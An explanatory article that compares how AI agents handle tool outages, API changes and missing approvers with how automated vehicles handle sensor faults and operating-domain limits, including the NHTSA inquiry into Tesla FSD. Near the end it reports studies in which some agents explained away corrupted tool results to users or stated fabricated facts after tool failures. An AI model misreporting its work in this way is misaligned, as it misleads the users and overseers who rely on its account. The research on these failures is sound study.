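# Tool outages, API changes and other degraded conditions in AI agents, compared with sensor faults in automated vehicles

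## What an operating envelope is and what counts as a fault

An operating envelope is the set of conditions in which a software agent is deployed to work and the actions it is permitted to take. Automated driving uses a similar idea. Before a vehicle drives itself on public roads, its maker specifies the roads, weather and speeds it can handle, and plans what happens when those conditions end or a part of the vehicle breaks. Comparable problems for a software agent include a service outage, a change in a supplier's data format, earlier instructions that no longer fit in its context window, and the absence of a person who must approve a payment. Designers can require the agent to stop whenever it is outside its specified conditions, or they can define several degraded modes in which it continues with fewer permitted actions. Choosing between these options requires a view of what kind of event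 the loss of a tool is.

An online shop might use an AI assistant to handle refunds. When a customer reports that a kettle arrived broken, the assistant looks up the order, checks the claim against the shop's refund rules and instructs a payment provider to return the money. If the payment provider stops responding, the assistant sends its request and receives neither a confirmation nor an error. This could count as leaving the assistant's operating envelope or as a fault within it.

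An AI agent is a program built around a language model that receives a goal, selects a step, carries it out and uses the result to select the next one. A tool is a function that the agent can call to fetch information or change something, such as an order lookup or a payment. Most tools work through an API (application programming interface), the fixed set of requests that one program accepts from another. The schema specifies the names and types of the fields in each request and reply, and which fields are compulsory. The context is the text the model works from at a given step, including its instructions, the conversation and earlier tool results, and it has a maximum length. An approver is a person who must consent before the agent takes certain actions. In the shop, for example, a supervisor signs off any refund above 200 euros. Tools, data sources, credentials and approvers are all dependencies,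 meaning things outside the model that an action needs.

### The vocabulary of automated driving

The usual starting point for road vehicles is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an SAE International standard that engineers call J3016. It sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the system drives within set limits and must be able to stop the vehicle without human help. The 2026 edition rewords the short descriptions of these levels.

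The operational design domain (ODD) is the operating conditions for which engineers designed a driving system. SAE International's 2021 definition includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, as well as the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. One of its examples is a vehicle that operates only on a defined military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour.

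Within those conditions, the system performs the dynamic driving task, which includes steering, accelerating, braking, monitoring the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning maneuvers and signaling to other road users. The task does not include choosing the destination or the time of travel. Similarly, the refund assistant's task includes handling one customer's claim but not writing the shop's refund policy.

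Fallback is the response when the driving task cannot go on as before. Either a person takes over the driving or stops the vehicle, or the automated system stops it. The goal is the minimal risk condition, a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Regulators and other standards bodies call the movement that leads there the minimal risk maneuver. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) quotes two slightly different definitions of it. One describes a maneuver that aims to minimize risk by stopping the vehicle, and the other, from the technical report ISO/TR 4804, describes the driving system's capability to move the vehicle between normal operation and a minimal risk condition.

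"Minimal" here is relative to what the vehicle can still manage. A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) lists places to stop that might qualify, including an active lane of traffic, a narrow shoulder, a parking lot and the front of a hospital emergency department. These stops leave different amounts of risk. Brettin and colleagues make the same point, partly because of an earlier simulation by several of them, in which a remotely driven car loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. Under their assumptions about braking and reaction times, they judged that response unsafe. A designer therefore has to justify a defined stop for each situation in which the system might use it.

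### Two triggers for fallback

SAE International names two events that call for fallback. One is a performance-relevant system failure, meaning a malfunction in the driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle that prevents the system from reliably sustaining its share of the driving. The other is an exit from the ODD.

Glare and fog are therefore operating conditions. The camera works as designed, but the light or the water in the air limits what it can record. If the ODD excludes dense fog, the vehicle exits its ODD when the fog closes in; if the ODD includes fog, nothing has gone wrong. A dead camera is a system failure even in clear weather. A vehicle can wait for fog to lift, but a dead camera has to be repaired. The system has to measure its surroundings to detect glare or fog, and test its own parts to detect a dead camera.

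Neither trigger requires an immediate stop. In one J3016 example, a Level 3 system loses a radar sensor, prompts the person on board to take over and keeps driving at reduced speed for several seconds. In another, a faulty brake caliper pulls a Level 4 vehicle to the left, and the system corrects the steering and continues in a "limp-home mode" until it reaches a minimal risk condition. SAE International also notes that weather and lane markings can change quickly, and that such transient changes need not count as an ODD exit. Its example is a highway system whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. On a short stretch without them, the system relies on a digital map or follows the vehicle ahead. When the lines disappear again for longer, it prompts the person to take over.

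In that last example, the same missing paint is either tolerable or a reason for fallback, depending on how long it lasts (its persistence). The refund assistant faces a similar judgment. A payment service that takes four seconds to answer instead of one hardly counts as having a fault, but one that doesn't answer all afternoon does, and the two look the same at first.

Engineers do not always sort events as neatly as the two triggers suggest. In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) compiled nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk maneuver and divided them into driving failures within the ODD, cases where the vehicle reaches or exceeds the limits of the ODD, and events that the design did not consider. They list local fog banks as failures within the ODD, alongside hardware faults in the sensors, but list the absence of reliable information from the sensor system under ODD limits.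 A fog bank and the useless image it produces therefore fall into different classes. Kröger and Brettin do not claim that their list is complete, and one compilation should not overturn the J3016 distinction, which is clearer. But it does show how easily engineers can put a cause and its effect in different classes when they write them down separately. They could easily do the same with "payment service down" and "refund cannot be completed" when classifying an AI agent's faults.

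### The edge of the ODD

ISO 34503, an international standard for describing ODDs, requires a system that reaches the "ODD border" to begin a minimal risk maneuver or hand over to a person who is ready to drive. Brettin and colleagues report that the standard uses this term without directly defining it. In effect, the border is one attribute, or a combination of several, that marks the limits of the ODD. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, cites the same standard to explain that a vehicle has to monitor its ODD while driving because the system otherwise cannot decide when to trigger the maneuver or request a handover.

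Shakeri also offers a way to write the boundary down exactly. An ODD specification is a finite list of statements, each of which compares an attribute of the surroundings with a permitted value. Shakeri's worked example has three:

- road type = motorway
- pedestrians present = false
- speed ≤ 60 km/h

Each statement is true or false at a given time and place, and the vehicle is inside its ODD as long as all of them are true. The attributes come from what Shakeri calls the operational domain: terrain, infrastructure, environmental phenomena and traffic. They do not include the condition of the vehicle's own camera. Shakeri also says that an ODD is specific to one vehicle system and changes whenever its sensor setup changes. A camera failure therefore does not take the vehicle out of its ODD, but the ODD that engineers wrote for the intact vehicle no longer describes the damaged one, which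 can now drive safely only in a smaller part of it, the restricted operational domain.

The refund assistant's envelope can take the same form, with three statements: the claim is at most 200 euros or the supervisor has approved it, the order is less than 30 days old, and the customer writes in a language that the shop supports. All three statements stay true when the payment service stops responding, so by this test the assistant is inside its envelope with a broken part. But the shop could add a fourth statement, that the payment service responds within ten seconds, and the same failure would then put the assistant outside its envelope.

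### What a system does after a fault

How well a system copes with a fault has to be described separately from the fault itself. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that automotive engineers were using words such as "fail-safe" and "fail-operational" with overlapping definitions or none. Their taxonomy instead uses four criteria: whether there is a fault, whether the system can maintain a safe state (one that poses no unreasonable risk), whether it still provides its specified function, and how its performance compares with the nominal performance, the level expected without faults.

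They combine the second and third tests in a single quantity, the operability o(f) of a combination of faults f. It is 1 if the system is in a safe state and provides its function, 0 if it is in a safe state but does not provide the function, and −1 otherwise. The classes follow from o(f), the performance still available, p, and the nominal performance, p_nom. The right-hand column applies the classes to the refund assistant.

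| Class | Condition | Refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | No fault; o = 1, p ≥ p_nom | The payment service works and refunds go out |
| Fail-operational | Fault; o = 1, p ≥ p_nom | Refunds go out as quickly through a second payment provider |
| Fail-degraded | Fault; o = 1, p < p_nom | The assistant answers questions and records claims, but pays nothing until the service returns |
| Fail-safe | Fault; o = 0 | The assistant stops work and passes its customers to staff |
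| Fail-unsafe | Fault; o = −1 | The assistant repeats the request and pays twice, or confirms a refund that never happened |

A class such as fail-safe describes a system under a particular combination of faults. Stolte and colleagues hold that a single combination the design does not cover invalidates a label attached to the whole system. An agent that is fail-safe when its payment tool stops responding may well be fail-unsafe when the tool returns a false confirmation, so calling it "fail-safe" without naming the fault tells the reader very little.

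The class also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Stolte and colleagues describe an electronic steering system with two motors. If one motor fails and releases the steering rack, that motor is fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the second motor alone can supply all the torque required, and fail-degraded if it supplies less but still enough to drive safely. In the shop, the refund function has stopped safely, the assistant around it is degraded, and the customer-service department may lose very little if its staff can issue payments by hand. Stolte and colleagues count a whole automated driving system as fail-degraded if the set of trips it can perform shrinks without becoming empty, or if the quality of those trips falls. The first condition is very nearly what a degraded mode means for an agent, with permitted actions in place of trips.

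One definition, that of "harm", does not carry over to the assistant. Stolte and colleagues take it from ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, where it means physical injury or damage to health and excludes damage to property or reputation. A refund paid twice injures nobody, so on a literal reading the assistant could not be fail-unsafe. The entry in the last row of the table assumes that the shop has decided which financial losses count as unreasonable. Until it has, "safe state" is undefined for this agent. Stolte and colleagues also question whether the faults of a complex system can be divided into discrete, countable items. That doubt is more serious for an agent whose context is missing a third of a conversation than for a motor that has lost power.

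Even when a fault is well described, the designer must decide how the system should operate after it. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) models three policies for a Level 4 vehicle after a fault: nominal driving, degraded driving, or only a minimal risk maneuver. The same fault calls for different equipment under each policy. An agent's designer similarly has to choose between an envelope with one boundary and one with several modes.

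### Counterparts in software agents

The vehicle conditions below correspond to entries in Kröger and Brettin's list, which includes sensor faults, fog, interrupted radio connections and changed conditions that no update has accounted for. The agent conditions are the nearest equivalents.

| Vehicle condition | What has happened | Agent condition | In the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor occlusion | Fog, glare or dirt limits what a working sensor records | Context truncation: earlier instructions or results drop out of the working text | The customer's request for store credit instead of cash has fallen out of a long conversation |
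| Sensor failure | A sensor stops, or sends false readings | A tool stops, or returns wrong results | The payment service is silent, or the order lookup returns another customer's order |
| Map or interface mismatch | The road has changed since the last map update | Schema drift, or a withdrawn API | The payment provider now expects cents where it used to expect euros |
| Lost remote operator | The radio link to the human helper drops | The approver does not answer | A 350-euro refund waits for a supervisor who is offline |

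The second row covers two different cases. A loud failure returns an explicit error, while a quiet failure returns a well-formed but wrong result, such as another customer's order in the correct format. The silent payment service is strictly neither, because the missing reply is easy to notice but doesn't show what went wrong.

Fog is only a loose match for truncation because fog comes from outside the vehicle, while the limit on an agent's context is built into the agent. The software that shortens the text may also be working as its programmers intended. So truncation is hard to place under either trigger, since it is neither an outside condition like weather nor necessarily a malfunction.

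A larger difference is that an agent's tools both supply information and take actions, whereas a vehicle has cameras and radars for sensing and separate actuators for steering and braking. When a camera fails, the vehicle loses an image, but the road is unchanged. When the payment service fails to reply, the money may or may not have left the shop's account. Repeating the request could pay the customer twice, and giving up could leave the customer with nothing. A vehicle can check whether a brake command worked by measuring its wheel speed. The assistant may have no other way to check, because the only record of the payment is with the provider that isn't responding.

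Tools also often belong to someone else. A vehicle maker selects its cameras, mounts them, tests them and can fit a spare. The shop does none of this for its payment provider, which may change its interface or limit its service for reasons unrelated to refunds. This is why the question about the assistant has no clear answer in J3016 terms. A payment tool that stops responding is a system failure if the tool counts as part of the assistant, but closer to an exit from the envelope if it counts as part of the surroundings. The first reading seems more useful, since the customer, the claim and the rules are unchanged and the assistant's other tools still work. Under that reading, though, the shop has to treat a component it cannot repair as its own.

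The closest vehicle case is the remote operator's link. Brettin and colleagues point out that it depends on cellular towers that the system's maker cannot influence, so even redundant networks cannot guarantee a connection. They describe an automated vehicle that reaches a construction site outside its ODD and calls a remote driver, who steers it through. If the link fails halfway, the remote driver cannot stop the vehicle safely, and the automated system cannot be relied on to do so either, because it is outside the conditions it was designed for. They propose restricting remote driving to places where a dedicated onboard system can carry out a minimal risk maneuver without the link. An equivalent rule for the refund assistant would be to start a payment only if the shop can later establish whether the money moved, even if the provider stops responding halfway through.

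## Automated vehicles that lose part of their sight

A car that loses its long-range camera on a motorway can still steer and brake, but it can no longer see far enough ahead to drive at its usual speed. In 2018 Colwell, Phan, Saleem, Salay and Czarnecki proposed that such a vehicle should work out which conditions it can still handle and keep driving within them, rather than stop at once. Colwell developed the approach in *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain* (2018), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo in Canada.

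### Changing the domain while the vehicle drives

Colwell's vehicle stores a version of its operational design domain (ODD) as data, and its software changes that version as the vehicle's capabilities change. The aim is to keep as much function as possible after a failure and to choose a response that suits what still works.

Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, describe how the design operates while the vehicle is moving. One layer of software does the driving. A separate supervision layer works in four steps:

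1. System health monitors check the condition of the vehicle's parts.
2. An "ROD Manager" (ROD stands for restricted operational domain) uses their data to determine which restrictions now apply to the ODD.
3. An "ROD Monitor" determines whether the vehicle is operating within those restrictions.
4. A "System Supervisor" takes that result and selects the operating mode, which may be an emergency maneuver.

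The response depends on where the vehicle is and where it is going. If the whole route lies inside the restricted domain, the trip continues, perhaps more slowly. If the route leaves the domain further ahead, the vehicle can look for another route. If the vehicle is already outside the domain and cannot get back by slowing down or changing lanes, it has to stop. A vehicle that continues at reduced speed is fail-degraded, and Stolte and colleagues add that the systems above a degraded component may have to adapt to it. For example, the planner would have to account for the lower speed.

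Colwell implemented the approach as a proof of concept and reports that the work brought the university's research platform closer to Level 4. This is evidence that engineers can build such a system, but not of how many crashes it would prevent. Colwell describes the results only as showing "promising directions for future work".

Colwell analyzed the approach's strengths and weaknesses. Nolte and colleagues point out that the version he published with four co-authors leaves to future work how the driving software itself should use the monitoring results. The supervisor can select an emergency maneuver, but the design does not settle how the algorithms that choose lanes and gaps in traffic would allow for a shorter sensing range.

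Nolte and colleagues think a vehicle should be able to adapt its tactical decisions to its remaining capabilities, for instance by keeping within a restricted domain. But these decisions can take seconds, and the vehicle has to counter a critical error much faster, so it may also need a redundant fallback layer. Nolte and colleagues criticize a design by Törngren and colleagues, which has one normal and one supervising channel, because it seems to allow only a switch between normal and degraded operation, without a graded response.

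All four steps depend on the health monitors. Nolte and colleagues distinguish monitors that check whether a single point in the system works from functional monitoring, which estimates how the condition of one part affects the driving as a whole. A camera with a film of mud on its lens could pass the simpler check because it still delivers images at the usual rate. Nolte and colleagues also note that Ishigooka and colleagues, in another fault-tolerant vehicle design, assume that faults are detectable and give no details of the monitoring. That is a reasonable way to divide up a research problem, but it leaves out monitoring, which mattered most in the Tesla case below.

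### From sensing range to safe speed

For a loss of sensing range, the vehicle can calculate the restriction. It must be able to stop within the distance it can see. If it travels at speed v, takes a reaction time t before braking begins and then slows at a constant rate a, it needs the distance

d = v·t + v² / (2a)

The first term is the distance covered before the brakes act, and the second is the braking distance. Solving for v gives the highest speed at which the vehicle can still stop within d:

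v = a · (√(t² + 2d/a) − t)

With a reaction time of 1 second, a deceleration of 5 m/s² and a sensing range of 120 meters, the square root is √(1 + 48) = 7, so v is 30 m/s, or 108 km/h. If a fault cuts the range to 60 meters, the square root is √(1 + 24) = 5 and v falls to 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. The calculation assumes a stationary obstacle, a level road and brakes in good condition.

| Sensing range | Highest safe speed, dry road (5 m/s²) | Highest safe speed, wet road (3 m/s²) |
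|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 108 km/h | 86 km/h |
| 60 m | 72 km/h | 58 km/h |
| 30 m | 47 km/h | 39 km/h |

Losing half the range reduces the speed a car can safely drive on a dry road by only a third, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. This is the main argument for a restricted domain. A car that had to stop after such a fault would abandon the trip, perhaps in a live lane, when slowing down would have been enough. The vehicle has to compute the restriction as it drives, because the safe speed also depends on the road surface. In the table, the same fault allows 72 km/h on a dry road and 58 km/h on a wet one, so a single speed fixed in advance for camera faults would be either too fast on wet roads or needlessly slow on dry ones.

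In an ODD written as Shakeri's list of statements, only the speed statement changes, from speed ≤ 108 km/h to speed ≤ 72 km/h. A car travelling at 108 km/h is in breach as soon as the new limit takes effect. Slowing to 72 km/h at a gentle 2 m/s² takes 5 seconds and 125 meters, about twice the distance the car can now see. Braking at 5 m/s² takes 2 seconds and 50 meters, but surprises the driver behind. A system that made an emergency stop at every breach would never reach its degraded mode, so the designer has to decide how long the vehicle may remain outside its restricted domain while it slows down.

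Real vehicles combine several sensors, so the loss of one seldom removes a fixed share of the range. Ferreira and Fallahi score each sensor's contribution to a capability as a number q between 0 and 1 and combine overlapping contributions as

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…

Suppose a car has two forward cameras, each with a score of 0.8, and a combined score of 0.96. If one fails, the score only falls to 0.8. If low sun dazzles both and cuts each to 0.2, the combined score falls to 0.36. A second camera of the same kind therefore protects well against a broken camera but poorly against glare. Ferreira and Fallahi warn that their rule is an engineering convention, not a probability model, and that engineers have to separately model causes that affect several sensors at once.

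They also check sensing in each direction, because a vehicle can have enough sensing overall but too little in one direction. Their case study uses synthetic values, but the point applies to any vehicle that has to merge. A car with a dead sensor on its rear left side might still detect objects 120 meters ahead and be safe at 108 km/h in its lane, yet be unable to judge a gap in traffic when joining a motorway. The sensible response is to choose a route that avoids the entry ramp.

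### Bounding the full domain by the fallback

Colwell's vehicle starts with a wide operating domain and narrows it after a failure. For remotely operated vehicles, Brettin and colleagues set the limit beforehand. They tie remote operation to a dedicated onboard stopping system, and the vehicle may operate only in conditions that system can handle, even while everything works.

Suppose a car's stopping system has its own sensors with a range of 60 meters, while the remote driver's cameras show 120 meters of road. The rule of Brettin and colleagues would limit the car to 72 km/h at all times, because above that speed the stopping system would be unreliable if the link dropped. Colwell's approach would allow 108 km/h until the long-range cameras failed and 72 km/h afterwards. Colwell's vehicle might then finish its trip, whereas Brettin and colleagues want theirs to go directly to a minimal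 risk condition.

Their rule slows the vehicle on every trip, including the great majority where nothing fails. But in an emergency, the vehicle only has to detect that the connection is lost, which is much easier than detecting that a camera's range has halved, and it doesn't have to estimate its remaining abilities. The stopping system would still need its own checks, because a fault in it would otherwise go unnoticed until the car needed to stop.

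Others have used mobile network quality as the criterion. Brettin and colleagues describe a framework by Hans and colleagues that adds a region to a remotely driven vehicle's domain after a model predicts how often the connection there will fail. Neumeier and Facchi proposed routing vehicles only through areas with sufficient network performance and adjusting speed to match that performance. Germany's 2025 regulation on remotely driven vehicles includes network coverage among the conditions that describe where such a vehicle may operate, but it also requires a function that performs the minimal risk maneuver.

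Brettin and colleagues reject network quality as the safety criterion because nobody can guarantee it, even with measurements taken in advance. A coverage map can show that a lost connection is unlikely on a given street, but the vehicle still needs a way to respond if the connection drops. If safety depended on the connection, engineers would also have to assign it an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, the ISO 26262 rating that sets how rigorously they must develop a component. That would be difficult for a public phone network. If an onboard system meets the safety requirement instead, the connection needs only ordinary quality management.

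In their proposal, an operator can still use network measurements to find areas where remote driving is practical, and a remote driver can respond to a slightly worse connection by driving more slowly. So the vehicle does have a degraded mode for when the link is weak. They insist on a single response only when the remote driver can no longer control the vehicle.

One example is a highway with a limit of 80 km/h. The automated system can drive there in dry weather. The remote operator can also drive there in rain, because the stopping system works in rain. Nothing on board can handle snow, so an authority could permit the vehicle on that highway in summer and refuse it in winter. If snow fell unexpectedly in summer, the automated system could still stop the vehicle as the snow began.

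Besides the loss of speed, remote driving can no longer extend the automated domain wherever the operator likes. The stopping system has to cope with the very situations that engineers excluded from that domain because they were hard, and Brettin and colleagues accept that a system able to do this is a Level 4 system. They leave the design of the maneuver to other work, so their argument is conceptual and has not been tested in a trial. The article declares that one of the four, Ole Hans, works for Vay Technology, which develops and operates remotely driven vehicles.

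A fixed boundary doesn't remove the need for detection either. Brettin and colleagues describe how a vehicle can cross the border of its domain unnoticed if its monitoring does not cover every condition. Near a sharp threshold, such as a latency limit of 250 milliseconds, it might do so many times in quick succession. This may cause no problem at first, but if a fault occurs while the vehicle is outside its domain, they think it could be "a matter of luck" whether it can still carry out its maneuver.

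### The investigation of Tesla's degradation detection

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is used in ordinary traffic, and its ability to monitor its own cameras is in question. FSD relies only on cameras to detect the road ahead and respond to it. Tesla's cars previously used radar as well. When Tesla began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021, it developed a degradation detection system, meant to detect poor camera visibility and alert the driver, and distributed it to new and existing cars as a software update.

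FSD is a driver-assistance system. The driver has to supervise it and intervene when necessary, so the driver was the fallback in every crash described here. Unlike a Level 4 system, FSD had no automated minimal risk maneuver.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024 after reports of four crashes in reduced visibility. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, an article on a car-complaints website, reports that a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian and that the other three crashes involved Model 3 cars. On March 18, 2026, NHTSA closed the evaluation and moved to a more detailed stage, an engineering analysis (EA26002). NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) defines the alleged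 defect as a failure of the detection system to identify a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. The engineering analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles from model years 2016 to 2026, up from about 2.4 million in the preliminary evaluation.

NHTSA counts nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes it reviewed, Tesla's FSD system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare or particles in the air, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In material that Tesla supplied, NHTSA found more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

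The fatal crash took place on November 28, 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it at the time. When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had received it, and it was concerned about the updated version as well as the original.

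These findings come from an open investigation and are not a decision that the cars have a defect. The count of nine crashes could be too low, since Tesla described limits in its data and labeling that prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA is examining six more recent incidents that may be related. Crash records also leave out the times when the system noticed fog and the driver took over without trouble. Dividing nine crashes by 3.2 million cars does not give a failure rate, because the number of drives through fog or glare with FSD engaged is missing.

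NHTSA followed up on July 2, 2026, by sending Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due August 12. The agency asked for the greatest distance at which the system can detect an object in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. The stopping-distance formula requires these distances, and a car that had them and could identify the current condition could compute its own restricted speed. NHTSA also asked which conditions the system cannot recognize.

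NHTSA also wants to know how long the system takes to recognize an obscured view, how long the alert takes to follow, and how long the driver then has before FSD disengages. Suppose that recognition, alert and the driver's reaction take one second each, that the driver is not watching the road until the alert, and that a stationary car emerges from the fog 60 meters ahead just as the view closes in. At 72 km/h the vehicle covers all 60 meters before anyone brakes. Raising the total delay in the formula from 1 second to 3 lowers the highest safe speed for a 60-meter range from 72 to 49 km/h. A vehicle that has to alert a human fallback therefore needs a tighter speed restriction than one with an automated fallback that reacts at once.

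The driver also has to understand the alert. NHTSA says drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions were impairing FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. It asks why Tesla, in a 2024 update, changed the color of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asks Tesla to assess a series of public statements. In one, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post about the system's trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who took that literally would have little reason to expect an alert.

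On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also said that its "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If that is right, the affected cars would need a smaller restriction in low sun, or none. NHTSA has asked for the tests behind the claim and a list of the versions that include the capability. Fog and dust would still block the view, because image processing cannot recover light that never reached the lens.

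### Why a loss of sight is hard to notice

A camera failure is easy to detect when the camera sends no image. Glare and fog are harder to detect because the camera still works. A monitor that only tests hardware would pass the camera, and the software would keep receiving images in which it finds no vehicle, just as it would on an empty road. An agent faces a similar problem when a tool returns a wrong answer in the correct format.

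The vehicle therefore needs evidence about its sight that does not come from the same images. Radar can provide it, because fog and glare affect radar much less than cameras. If another vehicle appears on radar but not on camera, the camera has missed something. A camera-only car cannot make that comparison. NHTSA has asked Tesla for everything connected with an internal document entitled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, though the title proves little about what the engineers concluded. Nolte and colleagues mention a check that Koopman and colleagues proposed, in which a vehicle occasionally performs a maneuver to test what it can still do. This suits brakes and steering better than cameras, but a car with a good map could test its cameras in a similar way by checking how far away it first recognizes signs whose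 positions are on the map.

Even with a good signal, engineers must set a threshold for when the detection system reacts. If it reacts to every hazy image, the car brakes or slows unnecessarily, which annoys the driver and endangers the vehicle behind. If engineers raise the threshold to prevent this, the system will miss some real losses of visibility. NHTSA has asked Tesla about each change since April 2023 that reduced false detections and unnecessary slowdowns in poor visibility, and whether any of them made the system miss more real losses. It has also asked for the counts of correct and incorrect detections for two versions of the software. Those counts would show how much of the problem comes from the choice of threshold and how much from cameras that cannot supply the evidence.

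The formula shows what can happen when a car fails to detect that its sensing range has shrunk. Suppose fog cuts the range from 120 to 60 meters and the car continues at 108 km/h. A stationary vehicle appears 60 meters ahead. The car travels 30 meters during its one-second reaction time, brakes over the remaining 30, and hits the vehicle at about 88 km/h. At 72 km/h it would just have stopped in time. Colwell's restriction would have prevented this crash only if the monitors had detected the shorter range early enough for the car to slow down first.

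## Tools that return errors and tools that return wrong answers

A degraded mode is useful only if something switches the system into it in time. That is fairly easy when a tool returns an error. If the payment provider replies that its service is unavailable, the refund assistant can act on that message. But if the order lookup reports that a kettle cost 39 euros when the customer paid 49, the reply looks like a correct one, just as a camera blinded by glare still delivers images. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how much this difference matters to an agent in the middle of a task.

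### Kraishan's experiment

The tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public test of how well language models use tools. In the part that Kraishan used, a user makes several requests in turn and the agent carries them out with tools that run as working programs, such as a file system, a trading account and a travel-booking service. Kraishan sampled 24 of these tasks, with a median of five requests each, and placed a layer of software between the agent and its tools. In each trial the layer either changed nothing or introduced one fault, once:

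- Timeout: the call returns a timeout error.
- Missing tool: the tool disappears from the agent's list and the call returns a message that it is unavailable.
- Renamed parameter: the tool rejects the call because it no longer recognizes an argument, a form of schema drift.
- Silent corruption: the call succeeds, but the layer moves a number by 20 to 60 percent, drops an item from a list or replaces a field.

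Silent corruption is the only quiet failure of the four.

The six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model, which deliberates before it answers, and an instruct model from the same family, which answers directly. The pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without its thinking mode, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and two versions of Qwen3. Every model attempted every task twice under each of the five conditions, for 1,440 trials. Another 480 trials, in which the Claude pair received an extra instruction, brought the total to 1,920. Kraishan excluded from the analysis 226 trials in which the planned fault never occurred, mostly because the agent did not call the tool concerned.

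Most agent tests record only whether the agent finished the task. An agent that overlooked an error and one that saw it but found no way around it then get the same score, although their designers would need to fix different things. Kraishan scored four things separately:

| Measure | What counts |
|---|---|
| Noticing | What the agent writes after the result treats it as a problem |
| Replanning | The next action uses a different tool or different arguments |
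| Recovery | The environment ends in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model |
| Repetition | The agent calls the same tool three or more times in a row after the fault |

A language model judged whether the agent had noticed a fault. It was given one tool call, the result and what the agent wrote next, but was not told whether there had been a fault. Kraishan also labeled a sample by hand, and the two sets of labels matched on 85.9% of the 92 trials that had both.

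To measure recovery, Kraishan compared the final state of the environment field by field with the reference run and counted only a complete match. This test is strict because models act partly at random, so two runs can end differently even without a fault. Pairs of fault-free runs of the same model on the same task matched in only 63.3% of cases, so a recovery rate is evidence that a fault had an effect only if the rate is clearly below that figure.

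### What the agents noticed and whether they recovered

| Condition | Noticed | Recovered | Same tool three or more times | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | not applicable | 0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% | +0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% | +1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% | +1.9 |
| Silent corruption | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% | +0.6 |

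The agents noticed 91.3% of the loud failures and 58.8% of the quiet ones. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of the fault-free trials in which the scored call had succeeded. Detection rates for the three loud faults were within one percentage point of each other, although a timeout calls for another attempt, a missing tool for a different plan and a renamed parameter for a corrected call. Kraishan concludes that agents react to the error message rather than to the content of a result. The comparison between timeouts and silent corruption supports this best, because both faults typically occurred at the second step.

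An agent can notice a corrupted value only by comparing it with something else it knows. Kraishan's examples include a fuel level higher than the tank can hold and a list that has shrunk since the agent last saw it. In 41% of the quiet failures, the agents did not treat the value as a problem, and in some of those trials they explained the inconsistency away in their report to the user.

Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery, to 39.9%. The rates for the other three faults are within the normal variation between runs. The rate for silent corruption is less reassuring than it looks, because Kraishan measures the state of the environment but not what the agent tells the user. If the refund assistant gives a customer the wrong delivery date, the shop's database is the same as if the date had been right, so the trial counts as a recovery.

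When the agents retried a tool, they mostly changed the arguments. They repeated an identical call three times in a row in under 2% of the trials with a fault. How long an agent should keep trying depends on how long the fault lasts, which Kraishan did not vary.

Agents recovered about as often when they noticed a fault (55.6%) as when they did not (55.7%). But these raw figures mix faults that are easy to notice and hard to repair with faults that are hard to notice and easy to repair. Among trials with the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed the fault. The ratio fell to 1.3, and was no longer statistically significant, once Kraishan also allowed for differences between models. Better detection may therefore not improve recovery unless the agent also has something useful to do next.

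### Whether reasoning models cope better

The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their instruct counterparts, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Recovery was about the same. The gap in noticing was largest for Qwen (16.6 points) and smallest for DeepSeek (4.0 points), where it could be due to chance. One of the DeepSeek models sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran.

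Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, report a seemingly opposite result. They ran four agents on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, introduced faults, and counted how often the final answer stated something false as fact. When they removed the step in which the agents reason in writing before acting, the share of runs with such fabrications rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, with an increase for every model.

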